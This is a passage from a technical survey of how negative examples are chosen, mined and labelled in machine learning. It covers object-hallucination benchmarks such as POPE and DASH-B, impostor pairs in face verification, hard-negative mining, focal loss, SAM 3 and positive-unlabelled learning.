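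Another approach is to change the training method. In *How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue that detectors still find unknown shortcuts after researchers have removed the known ones. One detector's training error fell sharply within about 100 steps, which they take as a sign that it had found something too easy, though it could also mean that the fakes were easy to recognise. They add carefully chosen noise to the network's internal features to disrupt fragile clues, and report gains of up to 8 points in average accuracy over earlier methods. This method doesn't require a list of every possible difference between real and fake images, but it doesn't show which shortcuts the detector had been using.

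### Matched or representative negatives

Matching removes differences that may exist in the real world. *Real-Time Deepfake Detection in the Real-World* (2024) instead trains on real and fake images as people encounter them online, to capture the differences that occur there.

Suppose that on some website 30% of fakes but only 2% of real photographs are exactly 1,024 pixels square. Learning that an image is that size multiplies the odds that it is fake by 15. A detector trained on a representative sample would use image size and give more accurate probabilities for that website, while one trained on matched pairs would ignore it.

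The case for matching is that such clues are easy to lose. The website might start resizing uploads, or someone trying to pass off a fake could crop a few pixels from the edge. The decoder's traces are harder to remove without visible damage, though heavy compression can weaken them. Matched training therefore seems better for a detector that has to work on many websites or against people who try to evade it. The high scores of some matched detectors on WildRF suggest that matching doesn't have to reduce accuracy much on ordinary online images.

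Matched pairs are a poor test of how often a detector will raise false alarms. The pairs in Li and colleagues' study came from COCO, which consists of ordinary photographs, while a website also has screenshots, scanned documents and heavily filtered selfies. In addition, half the images in a matched set are fake, which is rarely true of a website. A developer can train on matched pairs and still choose the threshold using a representative sample of images from where the detector will be used.

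If a hospital collects X-rays from everyone its doctors suspect of having COVID-19, the positives and negatives come from the same machines and represent the patients the classifier will be used on. But the sickest patients may still be more likely to have both COVID-19 and a front-to-back X-ray. A classifier that uses the X-ray's view as a clue would be more accurate at that hospital, but it would give doctors little information they didn't already have from looking at the patient. To make the classifier rely on the lungs, the researchers would also have to match the negatives to the positives by view, and the negatives would then no longer represent the hospital's patients.

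## Test negatives that are too easy or mislabelled

Vision-language models sometimes report objects that aren't in a picture, an error researchers call object hallucination. When the question is "Is there a car in the image?", this error is a false positive, so a model's measured reliability depends on the pictures used in the test and the absent objects included in its questions.

### Choosing the absent object

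Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, introduced POPE, which became a standard test for this error. It uses 500 COCO images, each with several of COCO's 80 kinds of object. For every image, the model answers three questions about objects that are there and three about objects that aren't. POPE has three versions, each with its own way of picking the absent objects:

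- The random version picks them by chance.
- The popular version picks those that are most common in the dataset as a whole.
- The adversarial version picks those that most often appear together with the objects in the image.

For a picture of a laptop on a desk, the question might be about a giraffe in the random version, a person in the popular version and a keyboard in the adversarial version.

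The versions were chosen based on an analysis of errors in four models' image descriptions. Of the objects the models invented, 42–55% were among COCO's ten most common kinds, which make up only an eighth of its list. In images with a dining table, 56–66% of the invented objects were among the ten that most often appear with one.

All three versions have the same images and the same questions about present objects, so any real difference in score comes from the negatives. Half the questions are negatives, so the true negative rate is (2 × accuracy) − recall. The next table gives the rates for three models from 2023.

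| Model | Present objects recognised | Random negatives rejected | Popular negatives rejected | Adversarial negatives rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 94% | 84% | 69% | 55% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 83% | 73% | 54% | 50% |
| LLaVA | 100% | 9% | 5% | 2% |

InstructBLIP's accuracy fell from 88.7% to 81.4% and then to 74.4%. LLaVA answered yes to nearly everything, which POPE's main score, F1, penalizes only mildly. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A program that always answers yes scores 67%, and one that always answers no scores 0.

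POPE can also run on unannotated images, using labels from an automatic segmentation program. With these labels, InstructBLIP's accuracy on adversarial questions was 63%, compared with 74% with human annotations. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the program's finer categories, but objects that the program missed would also lower the measured accuracy.

### Wrong labels in POPE

Human annotators miss objects too. For *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025), two people re-examined POPE's 500 images and agreed on a new label for every question. The missed objects included people behind glass, chairs hidden by a tennis player, and a strip of carrot in some coleslaw.

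| POPE's questions | Label wrong | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Present objects | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| Absent objects, random | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Absent objects, popular | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| Absent objects, adversarial | 2.2% | 7.3% |

An object that usually appears with the others in a picture is more likely to be present but unlabelled, so harder negatives have less reliable labels. This explains only a small part of the drop in InstructBLIP's true negative rate from 84% on random negatives to 55% on adversarial ones. Even if the model answered yes to every adversarial negative that was mislabelled or unclear, excluding those would raise the adversarial rate only to 61%.

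Mislabelled negatives make up a larger share of a model's apparent false positives when the model is better. Suppose 17 of 1,000 negatives contain the object, and a model accepts all 17. If it also wrongly accepts 10% of the others, it has about 115 apparent false positives, of which 15% are label errors. If it wrongly accepts only 1% of the others, it has about 27 apparent false positives, of which 63% are label errors.

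*CLOSE* (2026) reports a more extreme case, from a method that removes doubtful objects from a model's image descriptions. An older metric called CHAIR counted 440 hallucinated objects in Qwen3-VL-8B's original descriptions, but 127 of these were scoring errors. At its stricter setting, the method cut the count to 137, of which 123 were scoring errors. Actual hallucinations therefore fell by 96%, from 313 to 14, while CHAIR's count fell by only 69%. The edited descriptions also mentioned 15% fewer real objects.

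#### How the corrections changed the rankings

Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, dropped the unclear questions and rescored 17 models. By average F1, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth, InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second, and Ovis2-4B moved from third to first. The top twelve models had originally scored within 1.4 points of each other.

Most of this reordering came from correcting the labels of objects marked as present. InternVL2.5-78B had seemed to miss 254 of the 1,500 objects labelled present, but most of those 254 were absent or doubtful. After the correction, it missed only 78 of about 1,180. InternVL2.5-26B answered yes more readily, so it had gained more credit for saying yes to objects that were wrongly labelled present.

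The corrections also showed how easy the random negatives were. About 140 questions moved from the positives to the negatives, such as one about a motorcycle in a picture of a scooter. These questions made up less than 9% of the corrected random negatives, but they accounted for at least 51 of InternVL2.5-26B's false positives, which rose from 60 to 111. False positives roughly doubled for most of the models. Neuhaus and Hein doubt that the random version can measure such errors reliably.

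Labels for absent objects seem to be more accurate than labels for present objects in newer tests as well. In an audit for *PVFH-Bench* (2026), people judged valid 99.1% of the checked labels for absent objects and 95.3% of those for present objects.

### Searching the web for images that fool a model

POPE varies the question but keeps to the same 500 images and 80 kinds of object. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, describe a method of the same name that searches for pictures that make a particular model report an absent object:

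1. For a chosen object, prepare queries for pictures that might fool the model. One version of DASH uses a language model to describe such pictures. The other generates a picture and adjusts it to mislead the model.
2. Retrieve real pictures that resemble the queries from LAION-5B, a collection of about five billion captioned web images.
3. Discard any picture in which a separate object detector finds the object, and keep those for which the model answers yes.
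4. Group similar pictures into clusters.

Augustin and colleagues ran this search for 380 objects on three models, PaliGemma and two from the LLaVA-NeXT family. They found more than 19,000 clusters containing 950,000 images, about 50 per cluster. A cluster is better evidence than a single picture because it shows the model makes the same mistake on a whole kind of image.

If the detector in step 3 also mistakes a toy car for a real one, DASH discards the picture. The search therefore misses look-alikes that both programs misidentify.

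Augustin and colleagues used the results to build a benchmark called DASH-B. It covers 70 objects, with 1,341 images that lack the object in question and 1,341 that contain it. The next table gives some models' true negative rates, from Neuhaus and Hein's tests on the original POPE labels and from the DASH-B leaderboard. The 16 models in both sources rejected 91% of POPE's negatives on average, but only 40% of DASH-B's.

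| Model | POPE random | POPE popular | POPE adversarial | DASH-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 96% | 85% | 76% | 57% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 99% | 95% | 93% | 50% |
| Ovis2-8B | 99% | 95% | 91% | 45% |
| PaliGemma-3B | 99% | 97% | 95% | 26% |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Vicuna) | 96% | 90% | 83% | 10% |
| Average of 16 models | 97% | 91% | 85% | 40% |

The best model on the DASH-B leaderboard, GPT-4o-mini, rejected 77% of the negatives. Every listed model recognised at least 90% of the objects that were present, so the low accuracy comes almost entirely from errors on the negatives.

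Augustin and colleagues also fine-tuned PaliGemma on images DASH had found for it, and reported that this reduced its object hallucinations. The benefit could be smaller for mistakes that DASH doesn't find.

### Selected negatives and error rates in use

A model with a true negative rate of 40% on DASH-B may be wrong on far fewer than 60% of ordinary pictures. Suppose a model wrongly reports a car in one of every 1,000 pictures without one. A search through a million such pictures could find 1,000 that fool it, and on a test made only of those, its true negative rate would be 0% instead of 99.9%. Another model could make 50 times as many mistakes in ordinary use and still score perfectly on that test, if its mistakes were on other pictures.

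Turning a DASH-B score into an error rate requires knowing how common such pictures are in use. If they make up a share s of the pictures without the object, then

false positive rate = s × (rate on such pictures) + (1 − s) × (rate on all others)

If a model accepts 60% of DASH-like pictures and 1% of the others, it accepts 1.1% overall when s, the share of pictures that are DASH-like, is 0.1%, and 4.0% when s is 5%. We can't determine s from the number of images DASH found. Those 950,000 images are about one in 5,000 of LAION-5B, but the search examined only pictures close to its queries, and people's own photographs may differ from images on the web.

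Choosing negatives by searching for certain models' mistakes also distorts comparisons between models. PaliGemma-3B was among the best at rejecting POPE's negatives and second to last at rejecting DASH-B's, but it was also one of the models that DASH searched for mistakes. A LLaVA-NeXT model, from the other family used in the search, rejected the fewest of DASH-B's negatives, 10%. GPT-4o-mini may owe part of its lead to not being used in the search. Torralba and Efros had expected this problem with negatives chosen by running existing algorithms.

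*HII-DPO* describes a benchmark, MOH, containing only images that have one object masked out and that fooled several models of different sizes and designs. Requiring several models to fail removes images that fool one model only because of its quirks. But because every image was selected for fooling these models, MOH is better suited to testing a remedy for hallucination than to estimating how often a model hallucinates.

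DASH-B's failures are still real. A developer who sees a model report an absent object in 50 similar pictures learns what to fix, while a random sample of 50 pictures would probably include none like them. But estimating how often users will encounter the mistake requires a representative sample, and comparing two models fairly requires negatives selected without using either model.

### Harder questions for newer models

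Published DASH-B results seem to stop at models from 2025. The most recent are in *FINER* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which tested open models on both POPE and DASH-B. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an accuracy of 86.4% on POPE and 74.6% on DASH-B, InternVL-3.5-8B had 88.6% and 68.3%, and InternVL-3.5-14B had 89.5% and 55.8%. The ranking of these three models on POPE is reversed on DASH-B. Even within the InternVL-3.5 series, the larger model did better on POPE but worse on DASH-B, so progress on POPE doesn't guarantee progress on harder negatives.

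FINER makes negatives harder by changing one detail in a longer question. If a picture shows a cat and a door frame, the model might have to decide whether it shows a cat and a pillar. Xiao and colleagues first gave InternVL-3.5-14B yes-or-no questions with one false detail each. It correctly answered no to about 80% of the simplest questions, which named a single object, but to only about 20% of the most detailed ones, which added attributes and relations. On a second set of images, the figures were about 58% and 15%.

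The main benchmark uses pairs of multiple-choice questions, one true and one altered. A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly, so a habit of answering no doesn't help. Random guessing among five options would get 4% of pairs right. On the larger of the two image sets, Gemini-2.5-Flash got 64.4% of pairs about several objects right, and 49.6% of pairs that asked about something next to an object whose stated attribute might be false. Language models wrote the false details, another model screened them, and people checked only samples, so some of the supposed errors may again be wrong labels.

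Other tests use several images per question. *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 36.1% for 29 models, with Gemini-2.5 Pro at 64.4% and GPT-5 at 63.1%. According to *What's in Common?*, most models easily recognise objects in single images, but the best one scored only 35% when it had to reason across scenes. The models also hallucinated more when similar objects were present, which fits the pattern that POPE's adversarial version exploits. These scores reflect the difficulty of comparing images as well as rejecting absent objects, so they can't be compared directly with POPE or DASH-B scores. They also don't cover the strongest models of late 2026.

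### Impostor pairs in face verification

Face verification programs decide whether two photographs show the same person. Their negatives are pairs of photographs of different people, called impostor pairs, and the false match rate is the share of these pairs that a program judges to be the same person. Pairing people at random produces many easy negatives, such as a young man and an elderly woman.

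The US standards agency NIST measured how much this matters in its *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2019). It made 195 billion comparisons between high-quality portraits of about 700,000 people, taken in immigration offices. It kept each program's threshold fixed and restricted the impostor pairs step by step. The next table shows the results of one program, 3divi_003, for people from one of 24 countries.

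| The two people share | False matches per 100,000 impostor pairs |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (random pairs) | 3.7 |
| Sex | 7.1 |
| Age group | 7.2 |
| Sex and age group | 14 |
| Country of birth | 18 |
| Country of birth and sex | 35 |
| Country of birth, sex and age group | 71 |

Requiring both people in a pair to be the same sex roughly doubles the false match rate, because about half of random pairs differ in sex and the program almost never accepts those (0.3 per 100,000). Requiring the same country of birth multiplies the rate by about five. Across the 24 countries, matching on all three properties multiplied this program's false match rate by 11 to 69, typically about 20. The photographs and the threshold stayed the same, so only the choice of pairs can explain the increase.

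An earlier study, *Demographic effects on estimates of automatic face recognition performance*, found that restricting impostor pairs by race or gender also changed the threshold needed to keep false matches at one in 1,000. An operator who sets the threshold using random pairs will therefore get more false matches than intended if real impostors resemble the people they impersonate. Raising the threshold corrects this but makes the program reject more genuine pairs.

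Matched pairs are hard negatives, and in some uses they are also representative. Someone who wants to travel on another person's passport will probably choose one whose owner is of the same sex and a similar age. Random pairs from around the world don't represent accidental impostors well either, since a stranger who picks up a lost phone probably lives in the same country as its owner.

NIST's regular comparison of how programs perform on different groups, *FRTE Demographics* (table dated March 2025), now measures false match rates on pairs matched by sex, age group and region of birth. Each program's threshold is set to give an overall rate of 3 per 100,000. NIST then lists the best and worst rates among the groups formed by five regions, five age groups and two sexes, because a program can meet the overall target and still exceed it many times over for one group. In the 2019 data, women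 over 65 often had the highest rate. In the country shown above, pairs of these women had a rate of about 120 per 100,000, more than 30 times the rate for random pairs.

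## Collecting harder negatives and checking their labels

Torralba and Efros suggested countering negative set bias by borrowing negatives from other datasets, or by using existing algorithms to search a large unlabelled collection for hard ones. But they noted that this search, called hard-negative mining, biases the dataset against those algorithms.

### Borrowing negatives from other datasets

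Borrowing negatives takes little effort, but it can create a shortcut. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 cars and 1,000 negatives, and its makers add 1,000 negatives from a collection with a slightly different look. All the cars have the original look but only half the negatives do, so that look doubles the odds of "car" for the ideal classifier. An image with the other look gets odds of zero, even if it clearly shows a car. A real classifier won't follow the formula so strictly, but training still rewards it for using the look, as it does for a classifier trained on X-rays from two hospitals. The makers can avoid this by also borrowing cars, in the same proportion as the negatives.

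Borrowed images may also contain unlabelled cars. Carion and colleagues, who built Meta's SAM 3, faced this problem when they combined several training images into one mosaic. If the cars in one image are labelled but nobody has checked the next image for cars, the mosaic may contain cars that count as background. They therefore made mosaics only from datasets where missing labels were unlikely.

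Differences in naming cause similar errors. One dataset may label a canoe only as "canoe", which makes it a negative for "boat" when that dataset is merged with others. Carion and colleagues matched the labels to a hierarchy of concepts from Wikidata, a public database, so that every canoe also counted as a boat. Where a dataset's labels were complete, the researchers could then use any category missing from an image as a negative. Their collection of outside datasets has 136.6 million image-phrase pairs, and in 72% of them the phrase names something absent from the image.

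### The mining loop

Face detection shows why random negatives are often not enough. The detector in *Neural Network-Based Face Detection* (Rowley, Baluja and Kanade, 1998) had to examine about 83 million windows of 20 by 20 pixels in a test set of 130 images with 507 faces. A false positive rate of six in a million would have produced about as many false detections as there were faces. A few thousand random windows would contain very few of the patterns that cause such rare errors.

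Mining finds these patterns with the detector itself:

1. Train the detector on the positives and a starting set of negatives.
2. Run it on images known not to contain the object, so that every detection is an error.
3. Add some or all of the errors to the negatives.
4. Retrain the detector and return to step 2.

*Bootstrapping Face Detection with Hard Negative Examples* (2016) traces the method to Sung and Poggio's work on face detection in the 1990s. They built a detector from faces alone, ran it on a large set of images and collected its false detections, which were 6,189 patches that resembled faces. They used these patches to mark out the regions around the face examples that the detector should reject.

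Rowley and colleagues started with about 1,050 faces and made 15 slightly altered copies of each. Their first negatives were 1,000 images of random pixels. They then ran the partly trained network on a picture of scenery, added up to 250 of its false detections to the negatives, and continued training from the same weights. A typical run used 120 scenery pictures and selected about 8,000 negatives from 146 million windows, or one in 18,000. The finished system found 90.5% of the faces in the 130 test images.

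Each network started from different random weights and mined negatives from its own errors, so the negatives differed between networks. Two networks therefore rarely made the same false detection. Accepting a face only when both networks found it removed most false detections and lost few real faces.

In 2005, Dalal and Triggs used the loop to train a pedestrian detector of the type that Torralba and Efros later tested. They first trained it with 12,180 random patches from 1,218 photographs without people as negatives, then searched all of those photographs for false detections and retrained it once. This improved performance by about 5% at a rate of one false positive per 10,000 windows. Further rounds made little difference. That rate is still high for practical use, because it would produce 64 false detections in an image with 640,000 windows, the average in Rowley and colleagues' test.

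The number of mining rounds varies between methods. *Loss Rank Mining* (2018) describes boosted decision trees trained with a single round, and SVMs trained with many rounds on a small working set that changes each time. According to *Representation Learning from Limited Educational Data with Crowdsourced Labels* (2020), Felzenszwalb and colleagues proved that repeated mining leads an SVM to the best solution for the full training set. This works because an SVM has no loss on a negative that scores below −1, so leaving out such negatives doesn't change the best solution. Mining to the end therefore gives the same classifier as training on every window, but takes less memory and time.

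Taking negatives only from images without the object avoids mislabelling them but leaves gaps. Pictures of scenery contain few of the things that usually appear beside a face, such as necks, hands and collars. A pedestrian detector whose negatives come from empty streets isn't trained to reject a box that contains only someone's legs. Mining the regions around real objects would fill this gap, but only if the dataset's makers have marked every object.

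### Giving hard examples more weight

Neural networks learn in a long series of small steps, and stopping to scan a large collection for hard examples would slow training. *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (2016) introduced a method that finds them during training instead. The detector computes the loss for the candidate regions in the current images and learns only from those with a high loss. The method selects hard examples of every class, so it can select a car that the detector misses as well as a van that it mistakes for a car.

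Other researchers kept the older loop. *Bootstrapping Face Detection with Hard Negative Examples* applied it to Faster R-CNN, a detector in which one network proposes regions and another classifies them, and retrained both networks using the classifier's errors. *Unsupervised Hard Example Mining from Videos for Improved Object Detection* (2018) cites a pedestrian detector that combined mining with boosted decision trees and significantly outperformed Faster R-CNN.

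Focal loss, which Tsung-Yi Lin and colleagues introduced in 2017, keeps all the examples but changes their weights. If p_t is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, the loss is

−α_t (1 − p_t)^γ log(p_t)

where α_t sets the balance between positives and negatives. When γ is 0, this is the usual loss with class weights. A higher γ shrinks the loss for examples that the classifier already gets right. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *T-Rex-Omni*, still used focal loss for a recent detector, with γ = 2.

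In the earlier example, 1,980 walls and skies score 0.02 for "car" and 20 vans score 0.7. With the usual loss, the walls and skies contribute 40.0 and the vans 24.1. With γ = 2 and the same α_t for all of them, those contributions become 0.016 and 11.8, so nearly all the loss comes from the vans.

### Hard negative phrases in SAM 3

SAM 3, released in November 2025, provides the clearest recent measurement of what hard negatives add. Its negatives are phrases for things that an image doesn't show. Carion and colleagues generated hard negative phrases in four steps:

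1. Take a phrase that people have confirmed for the image, such as "gray Siamese cat".
2. Propose related phrases. One method looks up neighbouring concepts in the Wikidata hierarchy, which might give "tabby cat", "dog" or "Chihuahua". The other asks a multimodal language model for things that look similar.
3. Run the current version of SAM 3 on each proposed phrase, and discard the phrase if the model finds nothing.
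4. Compare what the model outlined with the confirmed object, and keep the phrase only if the two overlap enough.

The overlap check helps to exclude phrases that correctly describe something in the image. If SAM 3 outlines the Siamese cat when prompted with "tabby", it has misidentified the cat, but if it outlines something elsewhere in the image, there may really be a tabby there.

People or AI verifiers (language models fine-tuned on human decisions) then check that the object is absent. The verifier sees the image with no objects marked and decides whether anything matching the phrase should have been marked. In a test on food and drink, an annotator working from scratch took 71 seconds for each absent phrase. With AI verifiers doing most of the checking, the average human time fell to 6 seconds. The main training set has 146 million image-phrase pairs, and 88.5% of the phrases are negatives,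 or about 25 per image.

#### The presence head

SAM 3 first proposes many candidate objects and gives each a score. A candidate may look like a tabby in isolation, but the rest of the image can help to show whether a tabby is there at all. Carion and colleagues therefore added a presence head, a part of the network that estimates whether the phrase applies anywhere in the image. The final score is a product:

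P(candidate matches) = P(candidate matches | phrase is present) × P(phrase is present)

A candidate with a score of 0.9 ends up at 0.09 if the presence head gives the phrase a probability of 0.1.

When a phrase is absent from an image, that example trains only the presence head. The usual method, which also trains the model to give every candidate a low score, worked slightly worse. In a separate test, adding the presence head made the model better at telling whether a phrase applied, but slightly worse at outlining the objects that were there.

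#### Measuring presence and outlines separately

Average precision (AP) is a poor measure for SAM 3 because the test has tens of thousands of phrases, most of which appear only once, and because AP doesn't show whether the scores work with a fixed threshold. Carion and colleagues instead count only predictions that score above 0.5 and use two measures.

The image-level Matthews correlation coefficient, IL_MCC, measures whether the model correctly decides that an object is present, regardless of how well it outlines the object:

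IL_MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FN count the present phrases that the model accepts and rejects, and FP and TN count the absent phrases that it accepts and rejects. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.

The other measure, pmF₁, uses only images where the object is present. It matches the model's outlines to the true ones and combines precision and recall, averaged over ten overlap thresholds. The main score, cgF₁, is the product of the two measures, with pmF₁ as a percentage. The presence head raised IL_MCC from 0.77 to 0.82 and lowered pmF₁ from 65.4 to 63.4. Overall, cgF₁ rose by 1.5.

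Carion and colleagues tested the effect of hard negatives by training a smaller version of the model with different numbers of them per image. This version did not have the extra training for the presence head.

| Hard negatives per image | IL_MCC | pmF₁ | cgF₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 62.4 | 28.3 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 62.9 | 39.4 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 62.4 | 41.8 |
| 30 | 0.68 | 62.8 | 43.0 |

The first five hard negatives produced three-quarters of the gain in IL_MCC, while pmF₁ hardly changed. An IL_MCC of 0.44 corresponds to wrongly accepting about 30% of absent phrases, and 0.68 to about 11%, if 84% of the test phrases are absent, as in the public version of the benchmark, and the model accepts 90% of the phrases that are present.

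The threshold was fixed at 0.5, so a model could have improved its IL_MCC by lowering all its scores. The steady pmF₁ is evidence against this, because lower scores would also have made the model miss more objects that were present. The model probably got better at telling present objects from absent ones.

However, the test varied only the number of hard negatives, so it doesn't show that they are better than easy ones. A model trained with 30 random absent phrases per image might also have improved a lot. The first five hard negatives may have helped so much partly because they taught the model that a phrase can be absent at all. The benchmark also contains many hard negatives, so the gain could be smaller for phrases that are easier to reject.

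Even with hard negatives, the full SAM 3 fell short of people, with an IL_MCC of 0.82 compared with their 0.94. When Carion and colleagues replaced its presence score with the judgement of an AI verifier, IL_MCC rose to 0.86 and cgF₁ rose from 54.0 to 61.2.

#### Negatives supplied by the user

Users can also provide negatives after training. If SAM 3 outlines the wrong object, the user can draw a box around it and mark it as a negative. The model then suppresses similar objects in that image. In a simulation, three corrections raised cgF₁ by 21.6 points compared with using the text phrase alone. Some of these corrections marked missed objects instead of false detections, so negatives account for only part of the gain.

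Zhou and colleagues built T-Rex-Omni around this idea. The user gives an example of the target, such as a Chihuahua, and may add examples of things to reject, such as a muffin. The detector computes a similarity S_P between each candidate and the target, and a similarity S_N between the candidate and each negative. The probability is

σ(S_P − β × max S_N)

where σ converts any number to a probability and β is 0.3. For a candidate with S_P = 2, the probability is 0.88 if its highest S_N is 0 and 0.75 if its highest S_N is 3.

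T-Rex-Omni performed well on standard benchmarks, especially on rare categories. But its default setting in those tests generates negatives automatically, by moving and resizing the box around the target. The results therefore mostly concern badly placed boxes and don't show how much it helps to use a picture of a different object, such as a muffin, as a negative.

### Why mined negatives are more often mislabelled

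Mining selects images that a classifier classifies as positive, and some of them are positive. Suppose a collection of a million images has no car labels, and 1,000 of them contain a car. A classifier that classifies 90% of the car images and 1% of the others as positive would select 900 images with cars and 9,990 without. If nobody checked them, 8.3% of the mined negatives would be mislabelled, compared with 0.1% of randomly chosen ones.

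The share of mined negatives that are mislabelled equals the classifier's precision on the collection. It therefore rises as the classifier improves, which makes human checking more necessary. If the classifier accepted only 0.1% of the images without cars, it would select 900 images with cars and 999 without, and 47% of its mined negatives would be mislabelled.

The labels of these images are also harder to check. POPE's labels were less reliable for its harder negatives than for its random ones. People can disagree about what SAM 3's phrases cover, such as whether a particular vehicle is a Jeep. Three people annotated part of the benchmark, and comparing one randomly chosen person's answers with another's gave an IL_MCC of only 0.87. Carion and colleagues let annotators reject vague phrases or say they were unsure, which should prevent some errors.

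Some of this uncertainty carries over to AI verifiers. They were 81.1% accurate at checking whether every matching object had been marked, compared with 81.8% for humans, with the majority vote of other annotators taken as correct. These figures don't give the error rate for absent phrases, because the task has six possible answers and also covers objects that are present. Even so, AI verifiers can agree with people about as often as people agree with each other and still leave many cases in doubt.

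Loss functions that favour hard examples increase the damage from wrong labels. With γ = 2, a car mislabelled as a negative that scores 0.95 has a focal loss of 2.7, as much as about 330,000 walls that score 0.02 have combined. With the usual cross-entropy loss, it would equal about 150 walls. A classifier trained with focal loss may therefore learn to reject cars it had recognised correctly.

### Negatives checked class by class

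Many datasets treat an unlabelled object as absent. It is safer to record whether each class is present, absent or unchecked in a picture, as Google's Open Images dataset does for its roughly nine million pictures. A program proposed labels for each picture, and people confirmed or rejected them. If the program proposed "car" for a picture of a van and people rejected it, the picture became a verified negative for "car". The official scoring ignores detections of classes that nobody has checked in that picture.

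Negatives in Open Images tend to be hard because a program had rated the label as plausible. LVIS instead chose the images to check for each category at random, so its negatives should be easier and more representative of the COCO photographs they came from. Because of this difference, a detector could wrongly accept 1% of negatives in LVIS and 10% in Open Images even if it were no worse on the kinds of picture in Open Images.

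SAM 3's benchmark follows the same principle, with a handful of checked phrases for each image. Checking all of its roughly 207,000 phrases against all 121,000 images and videos would be impractical, because it would take about 25 billion decisions.

Class-by-class checking also changes training. If a street photograph has a verified label for "bus" but none for "car", it should affect the bus score but not the car score, so that the detector doesn't learn to treat unlabelled cars as background. The drawback is that most images provide negatives for only a few classes.

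### Learning from positives and unlabelled images

Sometimes a developer has labelled images of cars and many unlabelled images from the camera that the classifier will be used with. The unlabelled images have the right variety and proportions, but some contain cars. Positive-unlabelled learning is a group of methods that use such images without anyone having to sort them.

Charles Elkan and Keith Noto published a simple method in 2008. Let y = 1 if an image contains a car and s = 1 if somebody has labelled it as a car. Suppose the labelled cars are a random sample of all the cars, and call the labelled share c. Then for any image x,

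P(s = 1 | x) = c × P(y = 1 | x)

because an image gets a label only if it contains a car, and every car has the same chance c of being labelled. A developer can train an ordinary classifier to separate labelled images from unlabelled ones, and then divide its scores by c:

P(y = 1 | x) = P(s = 1 | x) / c

For example, suppose 1,000 images include 200 cars, of which 50 are labelled, so c is 0.25. The car is easy to see in 160 of the images, and 40 of these are labelled. The other 40 cars look exactly like 40 vans in the collection, and 10 of these cars are labelled.

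| Image | Labelled | Total | Score for "labelled" | Score divided by 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear car | 40 | 160 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Car or van | 10 | 80 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| Anything else | 0 | 760 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is correct. Treating all unlabelled images as negatives would give even the clear cars a score of 0.25, so a threshold of 0.5 would reject every car. The correction doesn't change the order of the images, so AP would not reveal the problem.

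The developer usually doesn't know c. Elkan and Noto suggested estimating it as the average score of labelled cars that were not used in training. This estimate is exact only if no car looks like a non-car. In this example, a fifth of the labelled cars look like vans, so the estimate is 0.225 instead of 0.25. The corrected score would then be 0.56 for the ambiguous images and 1.11 for the clear cars, but a probability can't exceed 1.

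A more serious problem is that annotators rarely label cars at random. They are more likely to mark a large car in the foreground than a small one behind a tree. If they had labelled 50 of the clear cars and none of the ambiguous ones, the method would give every ambiguous image a probability of zero.

#### Adding negatives that cover only part of the rest

Developers often have some labelled negatives as well, such as a few thousand vans from mining. These are useful but don't represent the rest of the world. Hsieh, Niu and Sugiyama (2019) developed a method for this situation in *Classification from Positive, Unlabeled and Biased Negative Data*. It has two main steps:

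1. Treat the labelled cars and vans as one group, and use positive-unlabelled learning to estimate σ(x), the probability that an unlabelled image belongs to the kinds that the labels cover.
2. Train the final classifier on the labelled cars and vans, and add the unlabelled images as negatives with a weight of about 1 − σ(x).

An unlabelled picture of the sky has σ(x) near 0, so it counts almost fully as a negative. An unlabelled car has σ(x) near 1, so it has almost no effect. The classifier learns a difficult distinction from the vans, while the unlabelled images supply everything else in realistic proportions.

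The method needs an estimate of how common cars and the labelled kinds of negative are in the unlabelled images. It also needs σ(x) to be accurate. If the labelled cars are all sedans, a pickup truck may look like something the labels don't cover, and the classifier will learn to reject it.

### Hard or representative negatives

Mining changes the mix of negatives, which affects the probabilities a classifier gives. Suppose a camera takes 100,000 images, 100 of them with a car. A boxy vehicle that could be a car or a van appears in 160 images, and in half of these it is a car. Another 10,000 images are foggy, and 20 of them contain a car. The table gives the ideal classifier's probability of "car" for three training sets.

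| Training set | Car or van | Foggy image |
|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 images | 50% | 0.2% |
| All the cars and vans, but only 1% of the other negatives | 50% | 17% |
| All 100,000 images, plus 720 similar vans from elsewhere | 9% | 0.2% |

Mining hard negatives by discarding easy ones makes the classifier overconfident that foggy images contain cars. Adding hard negatives from outside the dataset instead makes it underconfident about cars that look like vans, so it will miss more of them.

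The standard correction for a changed base rate doesn't solve this problem. If only 1% of the easy negatives are kept, it would bring the foggy images back to 0.2% but cut the car-or-van images from 50% to about 1%. A developer who knows how the mining worked can instead give each remaining easy negative 100 times the weight, or each van a tenth of the weight. Another option is to recalibrate the scores on a labelled, representative sample, which works unless two kinds of image with different true probabilities get the same score.

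Focal loss also distorts probabilities, even with a representative training set. With γ = 2 and equal weights for both classes, a classifier minimizes its average loss on images with a 2.4% chance of showing a car by giving them a score of 0.20. The distortion follows a fixed curve that keeps the images in the same order, so it is easier to correct than the effect of a changed mix of images.

Training only on hard negatives can also make a classifier worse at easy ones. A negative set of vans and toy cars doesn't train the classifier to give a dinner plate a low score. Rowley and colleagues avoided this problem by adding each round's errors to the existing negatives, and Dalal and Triggs kept their random patches. Choosing hard examples during training also gives some protection, because a plate that starts to score highly becomes a hard example. A fixed set of mined images lacks this protection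 because it doesn't change as the classifier does. The SAM 3 team repeated its search with newer versions of the model, which should have caught some of the new errors.

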